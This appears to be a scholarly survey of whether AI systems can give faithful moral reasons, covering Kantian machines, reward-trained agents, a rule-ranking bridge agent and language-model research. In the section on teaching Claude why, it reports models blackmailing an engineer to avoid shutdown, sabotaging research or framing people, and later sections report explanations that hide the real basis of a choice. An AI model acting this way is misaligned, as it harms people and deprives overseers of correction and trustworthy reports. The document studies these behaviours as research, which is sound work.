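In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006), Thomas Powers distinguishes three views of how Kant's test works. On the first, the machine simply checks for consistency and deduces what to do from the facts. Powers also discusses this view in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, where he worries that such a test might "do no more than forbid obviously contradictory maxims".

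The second view uses nonmonotonic logic, in which a new fact can defeat a previously reasonable conclusion. According to McDonald, Powers thinks Kant needs this logic because Kant's arguments rely on extra principles that have exceptions. It would improve the robot with the appointment, which could decide that it should keep going, then reverse that decision when it learns of the child. But a programmer would first have to make danger an exception, and the robot would have to look for danger.

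On the third view, moral deliberation resembles belief revision, in which someone who learns something new adjusts their other beliefs until they all fit together. This is the most promising of the three views because it resembles Vaccarino Bremner's own proposal that particular cases can change our principles as well as fall under them. But a set of principles that never mentions danger can be coherent, and a robot that ignores the child has nothing to revise. All three views concern what a machine should do with facts it already has, so Powers doesn't solve the problem of choosing a description.

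McDonald also reports Powers's point that Kant's test identifies only what is forbidden. Passing it therefore gives nobody a reason to act. Olson does derive a duty to help others, but the result is strange. The logic forbids an agent called Karli from never helping anyone in order to have leisure time. By Olson's definition of obligation, Karli must therefore help someone in order to have leisure time. A robot that took its reason from that formula would give its own leisure as the reason for rescuing a child.

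### Reading the conditions as reasons

Hooker and Kim's plans do well on the content test, because their conditions are mostly facts about the situation, and the machine can report those instead of the principle. The plans less reliably give morally relevant reasons. The generalisation test rejects the watch thief's reason, "I can get away with it", because it defeats itself when everyone acts on it, not because it is morally irrelevant, and the test accepts John Doe's name as a reason. The robot with the appointment gives a relevant reason, since an appointment is a kind of promise, but omits the most important one.

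A machine's answer is faithful if the machine checked those conditions before it acted. The answer is less clearly faithful if it cites a more general plan from which the programmer derived the rule, because that plan explains why the programmer wrote the rule but may have played no part in the machine's decision.

Balance is the hardest test for a plan to pass, as one of Kim and colleagues' examples shows. A pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another car follows close behind. Kim and colleagues compare a plan to brake with a plan not to, and both plans have the same two conditions, that the pedestrian is there and that the other car is close. Not braking conflicts with the pedestrian's plans. Braking doesn't conflict with the other driver's plans, because the cars might not collide, even if they probably will. The car should therefore brake.

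If the car then reports its conditions as its reasons, it will explain that it braked because a pedestrian ran out and because another car was close behind. But the car behind was a reason not to brake. Strictly, that condition shouldn't be in the plan, since the car would have braked with nothing behind it, but without the condition the explanation omits the risk to the other driver. A plan can require that an opposing consideration be absent, as when someone decides to cross the road if no cars are coming, but it can't include one that was present and outweighed.

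## Agents trained by reward and agents that rank reasons

A programmer who gives a machine a plan has to write down its conditions, which the machine can then cite. Reinforcement learning requires no such conditions. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, reaches a new state and receives a number called the reward. A negative reward is a penalty. In the standard model, a Markov decision process, the chance of reaching each new state depends only on the current state and the action. The agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Researchers call the resulting mapping from states to actions a "policy", but it is unrelated to the codes that policy-driven systems follow.

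### One number for everything

Knoks and Slavkovik consider "it maximized the reward" an uninformative answer to why an agent acted as it did, so they look for a better answer within the agent. They first treat the reward as a measure of the agent's own interests. An action is then good for the agent in a given state if its reward is positive, and right if it belongs to the best learned policy. A step that brings a penalty can therefore still be right if it leads to something better. This accounts for goodness and rightness but not for reasons. Because reasons come in degrees, as rewards do, the reward itself is the natural candidate for a reason.

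Their example is a choice between smoking a cigarette and going for a run. Suppose smoking earns 2 points for pleasure and loses 5 for health, while running loses 1 for discomfort and earns 4 for health. The agent receives −3 for smoking and +3 for running, so it learns to run. But the reward is a poor explanation of that choice, because the totals don't show that health made the difference. The agent would receive the same +3 if running were a great pleasure that slightly damaged its health.

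Knoks and Slavkovik draw two objections from cases like this. An action usually has several reasons for and against it but only one reward. Reasons also come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, while rewards are all numbers that can be added up. They concede that the first objection is weaker if an action can lead to several outcomes with different rewards.

Giving the agent a separate moral reward doesn't solve either problem, because it allows for only one kind of moral reason. The agent on its way to dinner could learn to stop for the drowning child, but its reward would combine the child's danger and the promise into a single sum. Its designer may know which facts raise and lower that sum, but the agent learns only how much total reward to expect from each action, not where the reward comes from.

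### Cake, ghosts and ranked values

Some designers have done more to separate morality from the agent's other goals. Knoks and Slavkovik examine three designs, of which the first is the least useful for giving reasons. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) describe an agent that doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. It can bake, kill, or first ask a companion which is right. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is ethical. If both possibilities are equally likely and a wrong choice earns nothing, the expected reward is 0.5 for baking at once, 1.5 for killing at once and 2 for asking first. The agent therefore learns to ask, and then does whichever the companion says is right.

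Knoks and Slavkovik credit the design for having a "true" ethical utility function, because this provides a standard for judging whether the agent's behaviour is moral. But by that standard, killing three people is sometimes best. If the agent killed them, it could report that killing was worth 3, but the report would include nothing about the three people.

Noothigattu and colleagues (2019) trained a Pac-Man that does well in the game without eating ghosts, although eating a scared ghost normally earns 200 points. Their program inferred a second set of rewards, including about −0.97 for eating a ghost, from demonstrations of the desired behaviour and trained a second policy on them. Another component selects at each moment whether Pac-Man follows this policy or the ordinary one. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the second set also rewards success in the game, so it mixes morality with self-interest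 and leaves no basis for calling any of the behaviour moral.

That verdict seems slightly harsh, because −0.97 is attached to a feature of the situation, eating a ghost. But the number is evidence only that the demonstrators avoided eating ghosts, and it could have been the same if they had done so out of boredom rather than for a moral reason.

The third design, by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2026), is the most promising. Their agent has several ranked values, each with its own reward function. It maximises the reward for the highest-ranked value, then uses the next value to choose among the remaining options, and so on. Because the rewards stay separate, each can represent a different kind of moral reason.

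Knoks and Slavkovik object to the fixed rankings, which keep the values in the same order in every situation. Their second criticism concerns "achievement", a value that stands for the agent's own objective. Achievement never ranks highest, but it can rank above other values. An agent that ranked it above keeping promises would break a promise if that let it finish its job a little sooner, and could then cite achievement as one of its ethical values.

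### A logic in which reasons can lose

In *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), the philosopher John Horty treats a reason as the "if" part of a default rule, such as "if someone is drowning, rescue them". *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding Horty's logic to an agent trained by reward. The logic uses a set of facts *W*, a set of default rules and a ranking of those rules, which may leave some pairs unranked. The agent accepts a set of rules *S*, and four terms describe how a rule δ relates to *S*. In the table, *Prem* means the "if" part of a rule, *Conc* its conclusion, ⊢ "entails" and ¬ "not".

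| The rule is | if | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| triggered | its "if" part follows from the facts and the conclusions of the accepted rules | *W* ∪ *Conc(S)* ⊢ *Prem(δ)* |
| conflicted | the facts and the conclusions of the accepted rules exclude its conclusion | *W* ∪ *Conc(S)* ⊢ ¬*Conc(δ)* |
| defeated | a triggered rule δ′ ranks higher, and its conclusion and the facts exclude this rule's conclusion | δ < δ′ and *W* ∪ {*Conc(δ′)*} ⊢ ¬*Conc(δ)* |
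| binding | it is triggered, not conflicted and not defeated | |

The agent looks for a set that consists of exactly its own binding rules, which Horty calls a "proper scenario".

In Baum and colleagues' example, an agent has to carry a package across a river by a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall in, and they drown unless the agent pulls them out in time. If the agent walks into someone on the bridge, it pushes them into the water. It has two rules:

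- *Wait*: if someone is on the bridge, wait.
- *Rescue*: if someone is drowning, rescue them.

*Rescue* ranks above *Wait*. The difficult case is one in which someone is drowning, another person is on the bridge, and the agent can reach the drowning person only by crossing. The facts then include the statement that the agent can't both wait and rescue. Both rules are triggered, and there are four sets the agent could accept:

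- *Wait* alone fails, because *Rescue* defeats it.
- Both rules together fail, because their conclusions contradict the facts and both rules are therefore conflicted.
- The empty set fails, because *Rescue* is binding and the set doesn't contain it.
- *Rescue* alone succeeds, because it is the only binding rule.

The same procedure covers the other cases. The last column gives what the agent could truthfully report in each.

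| Situation | Accepted rules | What the agent does | Its reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is on the bridge or in the water | none | delivers the package | It has no moral reason to give. |
| Someone is on the bridge | *Wait* | stays off the bridge | "Someone was on the bridge." |
| Someone is drowning | *Rescue* | goes to the rescue | "Someone was drowning." |
| Both, and it can do both | *Wait* and *Rescue* | pulls the person out from where it stands | "Someone was drowning, and someone else was on the bridge." |
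| Both, and it can't do both | *Rescue* | crosses the bridge | "Someone was drowning. Someone was also on the bridge, which was a reason to wait, but rescuing ranks higher." |
| The same, but it hasn't learned a ranking | either one | picks at random | "I had a reason to rescue and a reason to wait. Neither ranked higher, so I picked one at random." |

In the fifth row, the answer still includes the person on the bridge, even though the reason to wait was outranked. A Kantian plan could not include an outranked consideration like this.

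The agent detects the conflict between rescuing and waiting by comparing the first steps each allows. If the drowning person is to the south, a rescue must begin with a step down onto the bridge, while waiting allows any action except that one. No first step is compatible with both, so the agent adds the conflict to its facts.

The accepted rules then act as a "shield" that removes actions before the learned policy chooses among the rest. An agent that accepts *Wait* may still move left, right or up, pull someone out, or stand still. If it moves left, it didn't go forward because there was a person on the bridge, but it chose left over right because of the reward for delivering packages.

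### Learning from someone who objects

Baum and colleagues' agent starts without any rules. When it does something wrong, a human judge can tell it what it should have done and which fact was the reason. The agent adds the corresponding rule if it doesn't already have it, and ranks that rule above every rule it had accepted when it went wrong.

Suppose the agent ignores a drowning person and carries on with its delivery. The judge objects that it should have rescued them because they were drowning, and the agent acquires the rule *Rescue*. It can acquire *Wait* in the same way after pushing someone off the bridge. When it first has to choose between the two, it picks at random. If it waits, the judge repeats the earlier objection. The agent already has *Rescue*, so it only changes the ranking, putting *Rescue* above *Wait*.

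Baum and colleagues took inspiration from Ilaria Canavotto and Horty's *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022), which is about building up normative knowledge one case at a time. GenEth also learns from cases, but its ethicist has to score every relevant feature of both options. In Baum and colleagues' approach, the judge only has to name the feature the agent missed, which is how people usually object to each other's behaviour.

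*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* applies the method to an imaginary AI therapist that has rules to protect private data and to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The patient's location is private, so the AI therapist protects it and does nothing. An adviser objects that it should have reported the danger because it could foresee the harm. The AI therapist therefore gains a rule about foreseeable harm, which ranks above the privacy rule.

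The agent can learn more from the update than the judge intended. Suppose the bridge agent also has a rule to keep quiet near a hospital and was following it while it ignored the drowning person. After the judge objected, the agent would also rank *Rescue* above keeping quiet. That ranking happens to be sensible, but nobody considered it. Judges can also contradict each other. A judge who saw a toddler on the bridge might tell the agent to wait, and each rule would then have to rank above the other. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work.

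### What happened on the simulated bridge

Lisa Dargasz built and tested a version of this agent in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. It moved on a small grid and had three neural networks, one for delivering packages, one for rescuing people and one for predicting which steps would push someone off the bridge. An automated judge with fixed rules gave feedback in place of a human. After 100 episodes, the agent had learned both rules and their ranking. A display showed the rules as a graph and marked the facts and duties that applied at each moment, so an observer could see the agent's reasons.

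In 1,000 test episodes, the agent delivered every package. Someone ended up in the water in 631 episodes, and the agent carried out a rescue in each. It detected a conflict between its duties 44 times and pushed someone off the bridge 44 times.

Dargasz compared it with an agent trained on a single combined reward, using an earlier method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that calculates how much weight the moral rewards need for the best learned policy to be the most ethical one. This agent also delivered every package. It performed a rescue in all 874 episodes in which someone needed one, and it pushed nobody. It had learned that the drowning person would survive long enough for it to let the person on the bridge move out of the way. It had also learned where someone was going to fall in, and it went there to wait.

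The agent that couldn't give reasons therefore behaved better. Dargasz replies that it had learned the peculiarities of one simulation, such as the exact time a person takes to drown, and that these would be useless in the real world. Another experiment partly supports this. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, a reward-trained agent made only 61 rescues in 791 episodes. The agent with rules also did badly, with 99 rescues in 396 episodes, because its rescue network kept directing it to the old place. However, Dargasz had to retrain only that network, whereas the other agent needed a new calculation and complete retraining. On a larger map with three bridges, that calculation exceeded its two-hour limit, while the agent with rules still made 568 rescues in 577 episodes.

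Dargasz also made the outcomes uncertain. The agent started every run in the difficult case. If it walked into the person on the bridge, it had a 50% chance of pushing them off. The drowning person had a fixed chance of dying at each step.

| Chance of drowning at each step | Runs with a rescue, out of 1,000 | Runs with a push |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 761 | 456 |
| 11% | 719 | 458 |
| 30% | 413 | 450 |

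The agent tried to rescue the drowning person every time, for what would have been the same reason in every run. Dargasz considers this an advantage at 11%, since such a small change in the odds shouldn't suddenly make an agent behave differently. At 30%, however, the agent pushed people more often than it completed a rescue. Someone defending that choice would have to discuss the chance of arriving in time, but the agent's rules don't include it. Dargasz accepts that the odds ought to matter at some point.

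### How far the answers can be trusted

"Someone was drowning" passes the content test, and it passes the relevance test as long as the judge teaches the agent sensible reasons. But in both projects the simulation supplies the label "drowning", so the agent doesn't have to recognise a drowning person. A robot at a real river would have to distinguish one from a swimmer or a floating doll. If it got this wrong, it would give a false reason even though its logic worked correctly. The agent also can't learn a reason for which it has no label. For example, if a judge objected that the person on the bridge was frail, the agent couldn't learn that reason, because the simulation doesn't include frailty. Whether a label matters in every context is a separate question.

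The rules themselves do well on faithfulness. If we remove the label "drowning" and rerun the logic, the duty to rescue disappears. But the rules affect the agent's behaviour only through its networks, and Dargasz's experiments show several ways that behaviour can depart from the rules.

The simplest case arises when a reason applies but makes no difference. The delivery network submits a list of actions in order of preference, and the shield passes on the first safe one. If the top-ranked action was already safe, the person on the bridge didn't affect that step. An honest answer would therefore have to consider the list as well as the rules.

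Training can also hide a reason that matters. One simulation had two bridges, with someone standing permanently on the left one. Dargasz first trained the delivery network without the shield, and it learned to prefer the left bridge. The shield then kept stopping it, so it delivered nothing in 1,000 episodes. When Dargasz trained it with the shield on, it learned to use the right bridge and delivered every package. This agent avoids the left bridge because someone is standing there. But like the ant with deleted moves, it has lost that reason, because its network no longer proposes the left bridge and the shield has nothing to block.

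Dargasz then moved the person to the right bridge without any retraining. The agent crossed as before and pushed the person off in 438 of 1,000 episodes, because the network that predicted pushes had learned to predict them only on the left bridge. The agent's rule against pushing people was still in force, so if asked what it was doing about the person on the bridge, it would have reported a duty it was violating.

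The networks can also learn a different version of a duty from the one the automated judge applies. The judge required the agent to keep off the bridge whenever someone was on it, but the network learned only not to bump into people, so the agent walked behind them on the bridge. The judge also required the agent to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but the rescue network went to whoever was nearest. Feedback can't correct either behavior, because it teaches the agent which reasons to accept, and the agent disregards feedback that cites a reason it already accepts.

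### Why rescuing ranks higher

The bridge agent does better on balance than most of the systems so far, because it can name the consideration that was outweighed. But if someone asks why rescuing ranks higher, it can report only that a judge objected when it waited. The judge gave a reason for rescuing, which the agent already had, but no reason for ranking rescue higher. A human might explain that they could pull the other person out afterwards, or that the drowning person had only seconds left.

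The ranking is also the same in every situation, so Knoks and Slavkovik's objection to Rodriguez-Soto's values applies to the bridge agent too, although its rules at least take effect only when their conditions are met. Horty offers a remedy that neither bridge project uses, a "variable priority" theory, in which the ranking itself depends on reasons. The agent might have a further rule that rescuing outranks waiting if the person on the bridge can swim. It could then answer, "Someone was drowning and someone was on the bridge, but the person on the bridge could swim." That answer would pass the balance test, but it would require another label and another rule to learn.

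*Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) gives reasons numerical weights and estimates them with metaheuristics, which are general-purpose search methods that look for a good solution without guaranteeing the best one. With weights, several weaker reasons could together outweigh a stronger one. The bridge agent's ranking can't represent this. In the logic above, a single higher-ranked rule is enough to defeat another, so ten people on the bridge count for no more than one.

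Each number would belong to a particular fact, unlike a single overall reward, so the agent could report that the danger to one person weighed 8 and the risk to another weighed 3. It would still have to explain why it used those weights, and could do so no better than the bridge agent can explain its ranking. Knoks and Slavkovik list this work and Canavotto and Horty's among the few exceptions to machine ethics' neglect of such ideas, along with Faroldi's *Reasons-Based Artificial Agents* (2026), which also builds on normative reasons.

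The agent also never weighs its delivery against anything. In one of Dargasz's simulations, someone is stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The agent could drop off the package on the way by taking a slightly longer route, but it takes the shortest route to the person because its moral duties always come first. It couldn't tell a customer that it had considered the delay and found it less important, since the delay isn't among its reasons. Dargasz suggests adding such considerations to the rules, so that a judge could also object when the agent neglects its job.

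When two conflicting rules have no ranking, Baum and colleagues have the agent choose at random so that it doesn't get stuck. They require only that its actions be justifiable, and they consider following either of two unranked reasons justifiable. If two children are equally close and in equal danger, "I picked one at random" is a good answer. But the agent gives the same answer when one reason is much stronger and nobody has taught it that yet, because it can't distinguish equally strong reasons from reasons it hasn't learned to rank.

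*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* avoids the coin toss. Suppose the patient who plans to hurt themselves adds, "please do not intervene in my plan!" The assistant has a reason to report the danger and a reason to respect the patient's wish, with no ranking between them. The moral module allows both options and leaves the choice to the module that contains the original AI system. That module might estimate how serious the danger is and whether help could arrive in time, which would be far better than a coin toss. But it might also base the choice on which option best serves its own objective, and the moral module's record would be the same in either case.

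## Language models trained on written rules and principles

The bridge agent can cite only facts for which someone has supplied a label, so it can't learn that the person on the bridge is frail. A language model doesn't have this limit because its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. It can read that someone is frail and mention this in its answer. The developers then train it to behave well, and much of the moral guidance they use is in ordinary prose.

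Delphi, an early attempt from 2021, learned from crowdsourced moral judgements instead of written rules and principles. It answered a description of an act with a short phrase such as "It's wrong", which fails the content test. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) accept that Delphi models common moral intuitions well, but they distinguish predicting people's judgements from reasoning about morality. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

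Current language models give reasons readily and at length, which makes it harder to tell whether they have identified the morally relevant features and whether those features affected the decision.

### A policy to recall and a document that explains itself

OpenAI first described a training method called "deliberative alignment" in December 2024. A model receives a request with the relevant safety policy and writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies. OpenAI keeps the good examples, deletes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on what is left, so the model has to learn to recall the policy without seeing it. In a second stage, another model that can see the policy grades the first model's answers, and the grades serve as rewards.

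Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as a detailed account of the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have. According to a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode by Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), it has about 20,000 words, and Anthropic uses it to train Claude both on example answers and with rewards. The constitution gives reasons for much of its guidance. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the aim is to teach the model "how to think, not just what to do".

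The contrast is one of degree, since OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, a long document about how its models should behave, and gives reasons there for many of its rules. But the two kinds of training make different answers easy. Suppose someone asks for help getting into an ex-partner's email account. A model that has learned to recall a policy can most easily report that the policy on unauthorised access forbids this. That is no better than "Rule 3 required it", though a policy may sometimes be a legitimate reason to give. A model that has read why the policy exists can more easily answer that the account belongs to the ex-partner, who hasn't agreed.

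Neither model has to answer that way. The model with the policy had to compare the request with the policy's conditions, so it could report the facts that met them. The model with the constitution can treat it as another set of rules and answer that helping would violate its values.

### Teaching Claude why

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would stop this. They used three kinds of scenario, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did the harmful act 22% of the time on average.

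The researchers first generated many similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 responses that didn't take the unethical option, but this helped surprisingly little. They then generated new responses using extra instructions, such as to acknowledge uncertainty and oppose deception, and deleted the instructions before training. Training on these responses, which still avoided the unethical option but also discussed the ethics of the situation, worked much better.

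In the most efficient data, a user faced a dilemma, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by getting around some form of oversight, and the model gave thoughtful advice. The data contained no temptations for the model itself.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text, in tokens (short pieces of words) | Bad behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
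| Refusals that discuss the ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More refusals that discuss the ethics | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The model trained on the advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, so it seems to have learned more than how to pass one test. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn why some actions are better than others, and that demonstrations of good behaviour often aren't enough.

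Reasons probably accounted for much of the improvement, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. The extra instructions told the model to work within established rules and leave final decisions to humans, so the better responses also expressed different values. In the advice data, the last step mattered most: Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. Without this step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%. The rewriting could have improved the answers in several ways besides adding reasons.

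Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about admirable AIs. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, and they could give a character's reasons as well as its actions. With a large set of these documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

The explanations changed along with the behaviour. In one scenario, a man called Kyle is about to wipe the model, which has read emails showing that he is having an affair. A typical explanation before the training was that the model had to serve American interests and couldn't do so once decommissioned, though using the affair "could be considered blackmail". After training on the advice data, the reasons in one explanation included that a threat would use private information to coerce Kyle and could destroy his marriage, and that the company's leaders had properly approved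 wiping the model.

Judging by its explanation, the original model took into account the feature that made its act wrong but gave that feature too little weight. Its answer even does fairly well on the balance test, because it includes what counted on the other side.

That assumes the explanations are faithful, which these experiments didn't test. Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation that users see, not the model's internal reasoning. Their results show that reasons in the training text can affect what a model later does, but not that the reason a model gives for a particular action affected that action.

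### Finding the features that matter

Most tests of moral reasoning use short cases that leave out most irrelevant details, use words such as "steal" and "lie", and end by asking what to do. Kilov and colleagues point out that almost every remaining detail matters, so the model has little need to work out which ones are morally relevant. In real life, someone who finds an injured person in the street has to notice the injury among many other facts, such as the day of the week and the person's clothes.

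In each of two experiments in 2025, six language models and some members of the public listed the morally relevant features of 12 cases, weighted those features and gave a verdict on each case. The first experiment used published cases. The second used new ones, with loaded words removed and the relevant facts placed among irrelevant ones. Almost 600 other people in each experiment then compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them.

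Four of the six models identified the relevant features better than the public did on the published cases, and none did worse. On the new cases, none did better and three did worse. The results imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list would beat the human one in about 53% of comparisons on the published cases but only 41% on the new ones. DeepSeek V3 fell from 54% to 47%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 45% on the new cases. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as the public on the new cases.

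These differences are fairly small, and the comparison put the models at a disadvantage because Kilov and colleagues chose the best of several human answers for each case but used each model's first answer. The judges were also members of the public, who may have preferred one style of writing to another. Still, the researchers selected the human answers in much the same way in both experiments, so that selection can't easily explain why the models lost their advantage.

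*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had 53 people with training in moral philosophy write over 23,000 criteria for good answers to 1,000 scenarios. Another model checked which criteria an answer met. The main results cover the thinking traces that 14 models produced before their final answers. On average, the traces met 52.7% of the criteria about identifying relevant considerations. Scores ranged from 32.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69.1% for the largest Qwen3 model, with GPT-5 at 55.9% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 52.8%. In a dilemma about using AI for mental health support, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to consider the patients.

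A good answer can score near 50% because it doesn't have to include everything an expert can think of. When experts wrote essays of about 500 words that were meant to be excellent, the essays averaged 0.53 and 0.55 on the benchmark's overall score, where a perfect answer would get 1. Some models' scores are also hard to interpret because the companies release only summaries of the thinking traces, and a summary may omit a consideration that was in the original.

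In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) object that the philosophers' task was to list what an answer should consider, while the models' task was to write an answer. Zhu and Lazar gave seven models the philosophers' task for 100 of the cases, then checked how much of each philosopher's list appeared in the model's list.

| Model | Share of the philosopher's list in the model's own list | Score of the model's ordinary answer |
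|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The last four models are small and old, yet they did nearly as well as the others at writing lists. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models know what is morally relevant. Another possibility is that the task is too easy. A model loses nothing by listing extra considerations, and a general item such as "considers everyone affected" may match many of the philosopher's points. The ordinary answers, for which a model has to choose what to mention, separate these models much better. (They don't simply measure size, though. On a larger set of cases, the small but newer Qwen 3.5 9B scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4.)

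Zhu and Lazar also found more than twice as many points listed only by the models as points listed only by the philosophers. But the largest group of the models' extra points concerned how to write a good analysis, for example by connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The two sides were closer on facts about the case. Among points about consequences, harm and benefit, the philosophers had 917 that the models lacked, and the models had 878 that the philosophers lacked.

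### Adding noise

A year later, several of the same researchers studied irrelevant details again in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They reasoned that if a model can identify what is morally relevant in a case, adding irrelevant details should not change the features it lists. They generated 1,000 cases and added either a short emotional story or an unrelated chat. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then listed the morally relevant features of each version.

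A program compared two lists by converting their features into vectors, which are rows of numbers that represent meaning, and calculating how similar the vectors' directions were, with a score of 1 meaning identical. Lists from the original and noisy versions had average scores between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists from unrelated cases averaged between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but Kilov and colleagues (2026) conclude that it mostly did not change their content.

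This result is more encouraging than the 2025 one, and the models were newer. But the score is an average over features, so a serious omission may barely lower it. Suppose a model finds ten features in a case. In the noisy version, nine of them still have matches that score 0.85, but the tenth, that a child is in danger, has disappeared, and its nearest match scores only 0.6. The average is still 0.825. Kilov and colleagues accept that the change in the number of features might reflect a moral change that their measure misses. They also point out that a model could get a perfect score by giving the same generic list every time.

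Shaw and colleagues (2026) first used the emotional stories in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, to test judgements instead of lists. They chose mild stories with as little bearing on the dilemma as possible. According to Zhu and Lazar, such distractors could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a similar effect when a narrator expresses emotions that aren't directly tied to the act. Smaller models changed their ratings more than larger ones.

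The two kinds of result are compatible. A sad story could change a model's verdict without changing the features it lists as morally relevant. If that happens, the list may be a good account of what matters in the case but a poor explanation of the verdict, because it leaves out the story.

Some of these shifts are defensible, however. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models change how they assign blame when a narrator adds self-critical remarks. A remark like "I always do this" may be a plea for sympathy, but it is also evidence about what the narrator did, so a careful person might take it into account.

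### Whether the stated reason made a difference

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by changing something in a question and asking it again. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel et al., 2025) uses a simple version of this test, which inserts one word and measures how much the model's prediction changes. If the word had a large effect, a faithful explanation should mention it. In one case the word "exultantly" changed the answer, and the explanation mentioned it. In another the word "grayish" had a large effect, but the explanation did not reveal this.

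People rarely give single words as reasons, so in *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) change whole concepts in the questions, such as a person's sex or a medical symptom. They estimate how much each concept affects a model's answers and compare this with what the model's explanations imply. On questions about social bias, they found explanations that hid the influence of bias. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answers.

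A model's explanation has to cite the feature that made the difference to its verdict. It isn't enough for the explanation to change when the verdict does. A model that decides based on people's sex could defend one choice by the number of people saved and the opposite choice by the wrongness of intervening. Each explanation would fit its verdict, but neither would mention sex.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure of faithfulness is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

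(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictions were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. That improvement of 9.55 points is about 35% of the possible 27.5. Across all the models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped slightly more than those from other models that had given the same answer, so they seem to contain some information about the model that an outsider wouldn't have.

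Explanations helped least with moral questions. In Mayne and colleagues' dilemmas about which people a driverless car should kill, explanations provided only 6.0% of the possible improvement, compared with 42.8% for questions about diabetes, and for some models they made the predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues warn that the sets of questions differ in many ways, which makes it hard to say why the moral ones did so badly. Some of the shortfall is due to chance, since a model that answers inconsistently can't be fully predictable. But in the two models they checked across all the questions, most of the shortfall had other causes.

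In one example from Mayne and colleagues, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 let it continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. It chose the option that killed the men both times, although its explanation had mentioned only the difference between acting and not acting. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same question.

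GPT-5.2's explanation passes the content test if we read it as citing the fact that swerving would be an intervention. It also passes the relevance test, since many people think this fact matters morally. It fails the faithfulness test, because the same fact held in the second case and the model still chose to swerve. A single pair of answers can't prove that sex was the real reason, but a user who relied on the explanation would have wrongly predicted the model's second answer.

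Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked in another way for a mismatch between models' justifications and their choices. They gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models and had a model classify the responses by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with about 20% for people. The models wrote in much the same elevated style whether the dilemma involved a stolen meal or a runaway trolley. Some of them, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-minded justifications for choices that seemed to belong to a lower stage.

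Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", but the mismatch is weaker evidence than GPT-5.2's reversal, because Kohlberg's stages classify how people reason, and people can reach the same decision at different stages. For example, a person may keep a promise out of fear or out of principle. The uniform style is more worrying for the content test, because if a model appeals to human dignity in every dilemma, its explanations may give people little information about the one they are facing.

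### Weighing in words

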